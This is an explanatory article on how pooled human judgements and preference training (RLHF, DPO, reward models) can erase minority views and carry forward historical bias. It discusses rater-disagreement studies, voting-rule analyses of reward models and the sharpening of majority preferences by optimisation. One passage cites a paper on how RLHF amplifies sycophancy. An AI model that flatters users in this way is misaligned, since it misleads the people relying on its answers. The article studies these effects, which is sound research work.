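# How AI recommendations can sideline minority views and preserve old norms, and what safeguards exist

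## What does it mean for an AI recommendation to favour the majority or the past?

An AI recommendation is any output of an AI system that a person may act on, such as a ranked list, a score, a shortlist, a summary or advice. Some of these systems learn from people's judgements, which developers collect to train them, and some learn from records of earlier decisions. The language models behind chatbots also learn from huge amounts of text. Pooling judgements can drown out minority opinions, and learning from old records can preserve norms that a society has since dropped.

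Two invented cases show the difference between favouring the majority and favouring the past. In the first, a company wants a filter for hateful posts and pays three raters to label each example. Two raters label one post "hateful" and the third labels it "not hateful". The company stores the label "hateful", discards the votes and trains its filter on the stored labels. The training data then looks the same as if all three raters had agreed. In the second, a firm with a mostly male staff trains a screening tool on ten years of its own hiring. The tool scores new applicants by how closely they resemble the people the firm hired, most of whom were men. It can therefore favour men without anyone having voted for or intended that outcome.

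The filter shows majority-view bias, which means giving the more common opinion more weight than its share of support warrants, or leaving out the less common opinion. The screening tool shows historical-data bias, which means reproducing the norms or discrimination in records of past decisions.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that historical-data bias can arise even from perfectly measured data, if the world as it is or was leads a model to outcomes that people do not want. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but Google changed its results to show more women. The paper also describes an engineer whose model rarely predicts that women are suitable for a job. Collecting many more records of women does not help, because the labels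 are discriminatory human ratings of candidates. The paper classes this case separately as "measurement bias", since a rating stands in for actual qualification. Historical-data bias covers both cases, because in both a record of the past replaces a judgement that somebody ought to make now.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) offers a newer definition, under which historical bias occurs wherever a variable that matters for the task depends on a sensitive characteristic such as gender, "but in principle it should not". Someone has to decide what should not depend on such characteristics, so a claim of historical bias is always partly a claim about which norms a society has left behind, and statistics alone cannot settle it.

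Favouring the majority and favouring the past overlap because past data records whose views prevailed at the time. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) traces historical bias to unequal power encoded in data, and notes that datasets often inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. A hiring file that holds one verdict per applicant, for example, leaves out the manager who argued for a woman the firm rejected, just as a filter's labels can leave out a rater who was outvoted. But the people who prevailed were not necessarily a majority, since a few partners can set a firm's hiring norms against the wishes of most of its staff. The two biases can also conflict. After a society changes its mind, the old norm survives as a minority view, so a system that protects every minority view also preserves the old norm.

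### How the systems learn

A decision model such as the screening tool learns from labelled records. Developers choose a population (past applicants), the features that describe each person (education, years of experience) and the label to predict (hired or not). They set some records aside and fit a model to the rest, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Then they measure its accuracy on the records they set aside and choose a threshold that turns a score into a yes or a no. But if those records come from the same ten years of hiring, a model that copies the firm's old preferences will look accurate.

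A language model takes more stages:

1. Developers train a network to predict the next word across a vast body of text. For GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, OpenAI lists public internet data, data from partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. This stage already gives the model what *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) calls a statistical prior over human opinions: some views are likelier to come out than others before anyone has rated a single answer.
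2. Developers train the model further on questions paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions.
3. Raters compare alternative answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. If several raters judged the same pair, developers may pool their verdicts.
4. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons. It gives any answer a single score.
5. Developers adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before this stage.

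The last three steps make up preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some variants skip the separate reward model. In others, a language model makes the comparisons, guided by written principles. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that developers increasingly rely on such machine-generated feedback. People's opinions still influence the training through the principles and the text the judging model learned from.

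Disagreement among raters is hard to capture in a single score. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the usual method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors in measuring one shared truth. How much a minority's comparisons count then depends on how the score is mathematically fitted to all the comparisons.

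### Three majorities

"The majority" can refer to any of these:

- the view that appears most often in the training text;
- the view that most of the raters hold;
- the view that most people in some stated population hold.

People often confuse the majority of people with the majority in a model's training data, but the two can easily differ. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English as the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026. That figure is a share of websites, not of words or people, and it is far above the share of the world's population that speaks English. Someone who writes a great deal online, in a language with many websites, leaves more for a model to learn from than someone who writes nothing.

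Raters are a different group, typically crowdworkers, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and Anthropic's early pool was largely white. Sometimes the developer shapes the pool on purpose. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers screened out candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes them as saying "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The majority view among such raters therefore approximates the researchers' own. Current practice is harder to establish. Chalkidis reviewed three years of public documentation for six model families from five companies and found little on how the developers select and train raters.

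Neither crowd necessarily resembles the population. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models, all from 2023, with the answers that 60 demographic groups in the United States gave to 493 survey questions. The models differed in how well they matched the public overall, but the groups they matched better were largely the same (average rank correlation 0.67). They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, which probably no one would have guessed from who writes web text.

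A complaint that a system favours "the majority" is incomplete unless it specifies the population. Similarly, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that anyone who claims a remedy represents disagreement must state whose preferences define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup.

### Minority views and minority groups

A minority view is an opinion that fewer people hold in a given population. A minority group is a demographic or cultural group that is smaller or less powerful in that population, which is why women count as one in the mostly male firm. Despite the similar terms, holding a minority view and belonging to a minority group don't always go together. If most residents of a city want more car-free streets, the opponents may come from every group in town, and most members of a religious minority may side with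 the majority. Wu and Bodhwani stress that people with similar backgrounds still differ in their politics and moral intuitions.

Protecting minority groups therefore does not protect minority opinions. A company can recruit raters in proportion to every ethnic group and still have nobody who holds a given unpopular opinion. A model can also match the population's overall opinion while misdescribing the groups within it, as an example from Wu and Bodhwani shows. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose yes. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the correct total of 50% yes, although it is badly wrong about both groups.

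### Outvoted, under-weighted, erased

Suppose 30% of a population holds some view. This minority is outvoted if its view gets the full 30% weight, but only one answer is possible and the other side wins. It is under-weighted if its view counts for less than 30%, for example because only 10% of raters share it. It is erased if the data or the output shows no sign that anyone disagreed.

In the hateful-post case, the majority outvotes the dissenting rater, which is hard to object to because a post either stays up or comes down. The company then erases his dissent by keeping only the winning label. It could have taken down the post and still recorded that a third of the raters disagreed, using what researchers call a soft label.

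An AI system may be biased towards the majority view if the same group loses every decision, though a single loss is not by itself bias. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) borrow a standard from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Under this standard, a group that makes up x% of the people with a stake should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions. They give the example of a university that offers suitable courses but never appears in an AI system's lists. Any single omission is defensible, but a long run of them leaves the university with no influence. Majority rule in politics draws some of its authority from the same idea, since people who lose on one issue have a chance of winning on the next.

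### Why anyone pools judgements

Mistakes that differ from person to person partly cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the classic result about majority voting in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions. If a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and voters choose independently, each with the same better-than-even chance of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

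Suppose three independent raters are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time (0.064 + 0.288), which is worse than asking one rater, and adding more raters lowers the majority's accuracy further.

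The 78.4% is an average over unanimous and divided votes, which differ greatly in reliability. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by d votes is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each voter's chance of being right and q is 1 − p. For the 70% raters, a 3–0 vote is right about 93% of the time and a 2–1 vote exactly 70%. Three such raters will split 2–1 on 63% of posts, and on those posts the majority is no more reliable than a single rater. The whole benefit of using three raters therefore comes from the posts on which they all agree.

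Developers rely heavily on the general argument that pooling judgments reduces error. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) describes pooling labels as a common way to estimate the true label more reliably, and derives conditions under which a simple majority vote achieves the lowest error possible for any method. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, treats the majority label from three raters as the correct one for each post, partly because label error falls exponentially as the number of raters grows.

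The question "Is this post hateful?" fits each of Condorcet's conditions poorly. One condition is that there is a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. This need not be an objective moral truth; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society had already settled would do. But the question is often ambiguous. It could mean hateful under the company's rules, in most people's eyes, or to the people the post targets, so three raters can each answer a different question correctly and still disagree.

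The assumption that raters are competent is also doubtful. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the theory that people in a given social position often know things about it that outsiders miss. If a post uses a coded insult that most raters don't recognise, their chance of being right can fall below one half, and a lone dissenter is then more likely to be right than the majority. A lack of independence is harder to notice. Raters who never speak to each other still share a language, written guidelines and much of the same news, so their errors tend to coincide, and three of them provide less information than three independent judges would.

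Condorcet also assumed that a vote expresses a judgement. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that raters' answers to questions of value always express one. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a problem both for trusting majority labels and for treating every dissenting label as a minority view.

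When a question has no correct answer, a majority vote among raters exaggerates the majority opinion rather than bringing the label closer to the truth. If 70% of the public find a post hateful and a company asks three people at random, the majority label will be "hateful" 78.4% of the time, and more raters would push that figure higher. Coyne therefore accepts a majority label for matters of fact, but for community standards he wants the share of raters on each side, because the spread of opinion is what the developer is trying to measure.

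Majority rule can be defended as a fair way to settle a dispute, even if the question has no correct answer. Coyne thinks raters could have authority on this basis, as a sort of miniature legislature, if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT would not have met these conditions, and the company never claimed that they did.

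## What is lost when raters' disagreements are settled by majority vote?

In the invented hateful-post case, the company trains its filter on thousands of majority labels, then uses the filter's scores to remove new posts or rank them lower in people's feeds. It also tests the filter on majority labels, so a filter that always matches the majority label gets a perfect score. An outvoted rater's opinion is missing from the training data, the filter's decisions and the test that should reveal the problem.

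Majority voting can make a filter look far better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how abusive a comment is. The classifier ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 95% of the time when judged by majority labels, but 73% of the time when researchers also counted the labels of raters outside the majority (guessing would give 50%).

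### The HateXplain study

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what majority voting loses in HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post "hateful", "offensive" or "normal", and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), all three raters objected to the post but split between "hateful" and "offensive", which suggests that people draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. On the other 57.4%, at least one rater chose "normal", so raters more often disagreed about whether a post was objectionable at all.

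The researchers then trained BERT, a language model much older and smaller than those behind today's chatbots, to predict the majority labels. It matched the majority label for 80% of the posts that raters had agreed on, but for only 58% of the disputed ones. It was also confident when it confused hateful and offensive posts, giving the wrong label an average probability of 71%.

The accuracy that fell from 80% to 58% is agreement with the majority label, so a classifier that gave the same label as the outvoted rater would count as wrong. The majority label on a disputed post is also unreliable, since replacing one rater could have reversed it.

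A more direct measure is how often the classifier sided with the outvoted rater, which it did on 29% of disputed posts. The paper reports that roughly 70% of predictions on these posts match the majority, but the classifier's accuracy on them was 58%, so the 70% seems to include the 13% of predictions that matched no rater. Copying one of the three raters at random would produce the same two-to-one ratio of 58 to 29, so by this measure the classifier did not under-weight the minority. However, it erased the disagreement by giving each disputed post a single answer, often with high confidence, and no sign that a rater had objected.

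### Mistakes or different standards?

The outvoted rater may simply have made a mistake. Suppose all three raters share the same standard, but each picks one of the two wrong labels at random on 20% of posts. All three are then right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and all three make the same mistake with probability 0.002. They disagree on the remaining 49% of posts, which is about the rate of disagreement in HateXplain. A 20% error rate is plausible. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

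Muhumuza and colleagues could check for one kind of mistake because HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. When raters disputed whether a post was hateful or offensive, the researchers measured each pair's overlap by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 73% had an overlap of at least 0.3, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed on the label and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

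So raters who disagreed had mostly noticed the same words, which makes it less likely that one of them had misread the post. But a rater who skims, spots a slur and clicks the wrong label would also highlight the slur. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three raters per post and no demographic data, they cannot separate cultural differences from personal quirks or noise.

More raters would make it easier to tell whether dissent comes from random slips. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which 123 raters judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in each of 350 conversations. If 41 of the 123 dissent, random slips are an unlikely explanation. For each rater, the researchers fitted a few readable rules that predict the rater's labels from what a conversation contains, such as a false claim by the user or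 a change of subject by the chatbot. They then compared these rules with rules fitted to experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user was abusive, even when the chatbot had replied well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing outright, a case the instructions did not settle. Dissenters may therefore agree with each other because they misread the task or because they share a value, and clearer instructions would fix only the misreading.

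Even a unanimous label can be weak evidence of what raters believe. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes raters who give the answer they think the client wants because they fear losing money.

A 2–1 split on one post therefore proves very little. But a company that keeps the votes can ask the same raters again, or ask additional raters, to see which disagreements persist. If it keeps only the winning label, it doesn't know which posts to check.

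### Whose judgements disappear

Oesterling and colleagues also compared raters by age, education, gender and race. For most groups, the fitted rules picked out conversations that the group judged unsafe but the overall majority judged safe. A filter trained on majority labels would not learn these objections.

Comparisons between groups suggest what such objections look like. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat, the chatbot answered kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. College-educated raters objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, but raters with a high-school education or less did not.

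Its rules can only give reasons to call content unsafe, so the method reveals little about content that a group finds harmless but the majority condemns. The researchers also took a majority vote within each group, which hides any dissent there.

The bigger problem may be harmless content that outsiders condemn. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, with half the ratings from members of the group discussed and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and in most of those cases outsiders saw toxicity where members saw none. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. If outsiders dominate the vote, a filter can remove a group's harmless speech or leave up abuse aimed at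 it.

Letting members of the group decide doesn't fully solve this. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 raters about posts containing a slur that some people in the rater's own community have reclaimed as a friendly or proud term. The raters' agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was small and the posts gave little context, but a majority vote among these raters would still have overruled many of them.

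The gain from using only members' labels also looks small. Suvarna and colleagues trained one classifier on members' labels and another on the majority vote of members and outsiders together. The classifier trained on members' labels matched members' judgements on 75.2% of test posts, compared with 74.9% for the one trained on the majority vote, a difference of two posts out of 669.

### Soft labels and per-rater models

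A classifier can learn from soft labels (67% "hateful" and 33% "offensive", say) instead of majority labels. A per-rater model goes further and predicts each rater's label. A shared part of the model processes the text, and a small final layer for each rater, called a "head", outputs that rater's likely label. Muhumuza and colleagues tried both approaches on HateXplain, with heads for the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

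| Training method | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Sided with outvoted rater | Confidence in hateful/offensive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 29.1% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 30.8% | 64.8% |
| One head per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 30.7% | 49.5% |

Neither method raised accuracy on disputed posts. The test made this almost inevitable for soft labels, because a classifier that must give one answer picks the most likely one, which under a 67/33 label is the majority's. Soft labels can therefore change the classifier's confidence much more easily than its answer.

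The per-rater model failed for a different reason. To get one answer per post, the researchers averaged the predictions of all 106 heads. They acknowledge that this pools the opinions again and can hide a minority view that some heads had learned. The average also estimates what the whole pool of raters would say, whereas the test label came from three people.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, when raters label the data, for instance by replacing the hateful/offensive choice with a five-point scale of harm. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it scored models against majority labels, so a model got no credit for representing a minority view. The per-rater model's lower confidence is still useful, because a platform could use it to send contested posts to a person.

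Per-rater models are also least reliable for the people whose views a majority vote discards. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual raters' labels, across 46 datasets. The more often a rater disagreed with the others, the worse the algorithms predicted that rater. The number of labels a rater had supplied made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not help, although the study is correlational. Noise may explain part of the pattern, because someone who clicks at random will disagree with others and be hard to predict.

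### Choosing the jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the user decide whose judgements count:

1. A model learns to predict each rater's label from the text, the rater's earlier labels and the rater's demographic groups.
2. The user fills twelve jury seats by specifying, for example, six women and six men, or three Black jurors.
3. For each new comment, the program draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their labels and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median result.

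The real raters never see the new comment. Muhumuza and colleagues could not try the method on HateXplain, which lacks the demographic data the method needs.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The juries contained 2.9 times the share of non-White raters in the original data. On average, their decisions about whether a comment was toxic differed from a standard classifier's in 13.6% of cases, and the differences tended to fall on the comments that divided raters most. The choice of jury therefore affects decisions, but the 13.6% figure doesn't show whether the new decisions were better.

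Information about a rater's demographic groups improved predictions of their scores much less than information about the individual rater. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the standard classifier missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 for a version that used only demographic groups, and to 0.61 for the full model. Later evidence on demographics is mixed. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of attributes substantially help explain toxicity labels, although a 2023 study of the same data had found no benefit from using attributes one at a time.

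Newer models have improved on the 2022 design. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a model that predicts raters' judgments more accurately than jury learning on safety data with a lot of disagreement. The model in Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease's *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (2026) needs only each rater's group, which intrudes less on privacy. It predicts how each group would judge a post aimed at any given group, and the user decides how much weight each group gets. With all the weight on the targeted group, it beat two earlier methods and narrowed the gap between the groups it protects best and worst. But it caught only 53% of the toxic posts aimed at Asian people, compared with 70% of those aimed at Black people.

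Users can also abuse this choice. Gordon and colleagues warn that a jury of racists produces a racist classifier, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions the platform is responsible for. They want platforms to publish who sits on their juries.

### Who has to read the abuse

Giving targeted groups more say requires some of their members to read abuse aimed at their group. If a group supplies 2% of a company's raters and the company sends them every post about the group, a few people end up reading most of the abuse.

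Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 professional moderators at one company. At work, 77% encountered hate speech. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and those who saw distressing content daily fared worse than those who saw it less often. The survey did not examine whether people suffer more when the abuse targets their own group. Participants in a 16-person workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026) feared that such abuse adds to the stress queer workers already face. They also pointed out that a queer rater in a hostile country may be unable to explain the distress to anyone without being outed.

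Suvarna and colleagues paid their raters at least $16 an hour, warned them about the content and gave them a guide to mental health resources. Muhumuza and colleagues would make such work strictly opt-in. Jury learning could reduce raters' exposure to such content, because it reuses old labels instead of asking people to read each new post. But the model then predicts how people would judge a post they never saw, and it may well be least accurate for those who disagree with the rest of their group.

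## How does preference training treat a minority opinion?

Training a filter on majority labels discards the judgments of outvoted raters. Preference training can keep more of them, because every comparison can go into the data separately, even when the rater disagrees with most others. The first stage, fitting the reward model, tends to favour answers that few people dislike, and can even rank a minority's favourite above the majority's. But the second stage, optimising the language model against that reward, makes the model give whichever answer scores highest almost every time, even if its lead is modest.

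### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer x to answer y, if their scores are r(x) and r(y):

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1.39 gives 80%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

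Halpern and colleagues explain what preference training does when raters disagree. They take an ideal case, in which the developer knows exactly what share of people prefers each answer to each other answer and can give every answer its own score. The reward model then ranks the answers by their Borda scores, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. The predicted win rate rises with the reward model's score, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

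Suppose 100 raters rank three answers from best to worst. Fifty-one rank them A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Results against the other two | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% against B, 51% against C | 0.51 | 2 |
| B | 49% against A, 100% against C | 0.745 | 1 |
| C | 49% against A, 0% against B | 0.245 | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although most raters rank A first. B is the compromise because nobody ranks it last, whereas 49 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. Critics have long complained that such a rule rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

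So the reward model can score the answer a minority likes least below an alternative that the majority finds acceptable. It helps a minority much less when the answer they prefer is unpopular with other raters. If 30% of raters rank an answer first and 70% rank it last, its Borda score is 0.30, however strongly the 30% feel about it.

B's victory also depends on C, an answer that nobody ranks first. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49. With C, B wins if C makes up more than 2% of the answers that raters compare. The language model that generates the answers determines that percentage, not the raters. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related weakness, which is that adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the scores of the other answers even though nobody's opinion has changed. Language models tend to produce many such rewordings.

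A single scale also cannot reproduce all three results in the example. The best-fitting scores imply that only 33% of raters prefer A to B, when 51% do, because the same three scores have to fit both A's narrow wins and B's landslide over C.

### When the majority's favourite wins

The outcome changes if the developer first reduces each comparison to a majority label, which Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and A comes first because it beats both B and C. The labels would be the same if A had beaten B by 99 to 1, so the 49 raters who rank A last have no influence on the scores.

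Majorities can prevail even without this step. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why preference training works so well in practice when, in theory, it can fail to pick an answer that beats all the others. They attribute this success to developers usually paying only one rater per comparison. They prove that if exactly one rater judges each pair of answers, the reward model gives the highest score to any answer that beats all the others. If the comparisons produce a consistent ranking, the model also reproduces that ranking. This is because every comparison ends 1–0, so the Borda and Copeland rules give the same ranking.

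But the "majority" in each comparison is then one person. If a developer asks a single rater to compare A with B in the example, that rater has a 49% chance of picking B. The theorem therefore guarantees that the reward model matches its data, which may differ from what most people want. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule largely incidental, because it results from the cost of hiring a second rater. The reward model must also score answers to prompts that no rater has seen, so it probably pools different raters' verdicts on similar questions anyway.

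Both the Borda and the Copeland results assume that each answer can have its own score. Real reward models score every answer with the same network, so raising one answer's score changes others too. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, considers reward models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. When fitted with the Bradley–Terry method, such a model can violate majority preferences, and can even rank an answer above one that every rater prefers to it. Reweighting the comparisons can prevent both failures, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). The Borda result is best read as a tendency from which individual reward models may depart.

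### From scores to answers

Once the reward model is ready, the developer adjusts the language model to maximise

average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where β sets the price of drifting away from the reference model. Write π(x) for the probability that the trained model gives answer x, and π_ref(x) for the probability that the reference model gives it. The divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the trained model's answers.

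At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This requires r(x) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

π(x) proportional to π_ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

Now suppose there are only two answers, and a share p of raters prefers x to y. The Bradley–Terry scores can fit this exactly, with e^(r(x) − r(y)) = p/(1 − p). Substituting this into the previous line gives the odds of getting x rather than y:

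π(x)/π(y) = π_ref(x)/π_ref(y) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a more compact form of the same result. The probability of each answer is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer.

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. If 80% of raters prefer x, the odds among raters are 4 to 1, and the trained model's odds of choosing x are 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1. The table assumes that the reference model gives both answers equally often.

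| Raters who prefer x | Replies with x at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

The model expresses opinions in the same proportions as the raters only when β = 1. Slocum and colleagues, citing work from 2022 to 2024, report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, an opinion that a fifth of raters hold would appear in about one reply in a million. This can happen without anyone intending to suppress the opinion, because the developer may have chosen β only to keep the model's writing fluent or its scores high.

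Some papers, including Halpern and colleagues' and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β in them means stronger optimisation. Their β of 10 corresponds to 0.1 here.

### Preference collapse and the reference model

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the trained model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. If raters favor one answer over another by 51 to 49, and there is no penalty for drifting from the original model, the model earns the most reward by giving the 51% answer every time. Better measurement of people's preferences would not prevent this, because it happens even when the reward model captures the split perfectly.

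The penalty also biases the trained model towards the reference model's habits. If raters are evenly split but the reference model gives x nine times out of ten, the trained model also gives x nine times out of ten, whatever the value of β. This bias can even outweigh a majority of raters. Suppose 55% of them prefer x, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives y nine times out of ten. The trained model then gives y in about 55% of replies, because y was more common in the training text. If 80% of raters preferred x, with the same β, the reference model would have to give y about a million times as often as x to produce even a tie.

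Such lopsided reference models do occur. In the 2024 experiments, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two models that are small and old by today's standards. The reference model very often gave one answer in the pair nearly all the probability. The researchers suspect that answer length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. If so, the imbalance may reflect wording more than opinion, since a model can express one view in many ways and the probability of that view is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings.

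*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes another effect of a confident reference model. Preference training shifts a behaviour less when the model was less undecided beforehand, and barely shifts it when the model already behaves one way almost every time. It is therefore hard to use raters' comparisons to bring back a view that earlier training on text has nearly eliminated from the model's answers.

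The two-answer formula also assumes that training runs all the way to the optimum. Stopping early weakens the effect, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the model is still moving toward a biased target. The formula describes that target, but finding out how far today's chatbots have moved toward it requires measurement.

### More than two answers

Slocum and colleagues show that p^(1/β) also applies to three or more answers under a stronger assumption, that one set of scores can explain everyone's choices. In that case, p is the share of raters who like an answer best. The example with A, B and C does not meet that assumption.

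*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a more general result. It concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant of preference training that skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum. DPO gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times its strength raised to the power 1/β, where strength is e raised to the answer's Bradley–Terry score. The formula requires raters to disagree enough to keep the scores finite, as they do in 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of preferences in OpenAI's CoVal dataset.

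Applied to the 100 raters, with equal reference probabilities, the formula gives these shares:

| Answer | Raters who rank it first | Replies at β = 1 | Replies at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 29% | 0.08% |
| B | 49% | 58% | 99.9% |
| C | 0% | 13% | close to 0% |

Even β = 1 no longer preserves the raters' first choices. At β = 0.1, the answer that most raters like best appears about once in 1,200 replies. The optimisation has amplified the compromise, which is also the minority's favourite. If the developer had first reduced the comparisons to majority labels, the same 100 raters' data would have pushed the model towards giving A every time. This data-processing step, which users never hear about, determines which group's favourite the model favours.

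The effect of B's near-monopoly on minority views depends on what B contains. B could be a reply that sets out both sides fairly rather than a single opinion. If raters on each side can accept such a reply, preference training could lead the model to give it almost every time, and the minority view would reach more people than if the model gave one-sided answers in proportion to each side's support. If B is a vague reply that avoids the question, users who receive it see neither view.

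DPO resembles Borda's rule, but Holliday and colleagues show that it violates a voting principle called positive involvement, which the standard probabilistic version of Borda's rule satisfies. The principle says that adding a voter who ranks a candidate first should never hurt that candidate. Under DPO, adding a rater who likes an answer best can sometimes make the trained model less likely to give it.

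### Noise or dissent?

Sharpening is useful if the minority's labels are mistakes. Suppose all raters prefer x, but each clicks the wrong button 20% of the time. The data then split 80/20, and a model that gives x 99.9999% of the time is doing what everybody wants. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters disagree on 37% of comparisons, much of it probably through random error. They designed a training method that lets developers reduce the sharpening, but they got the best results when they left some of it in.

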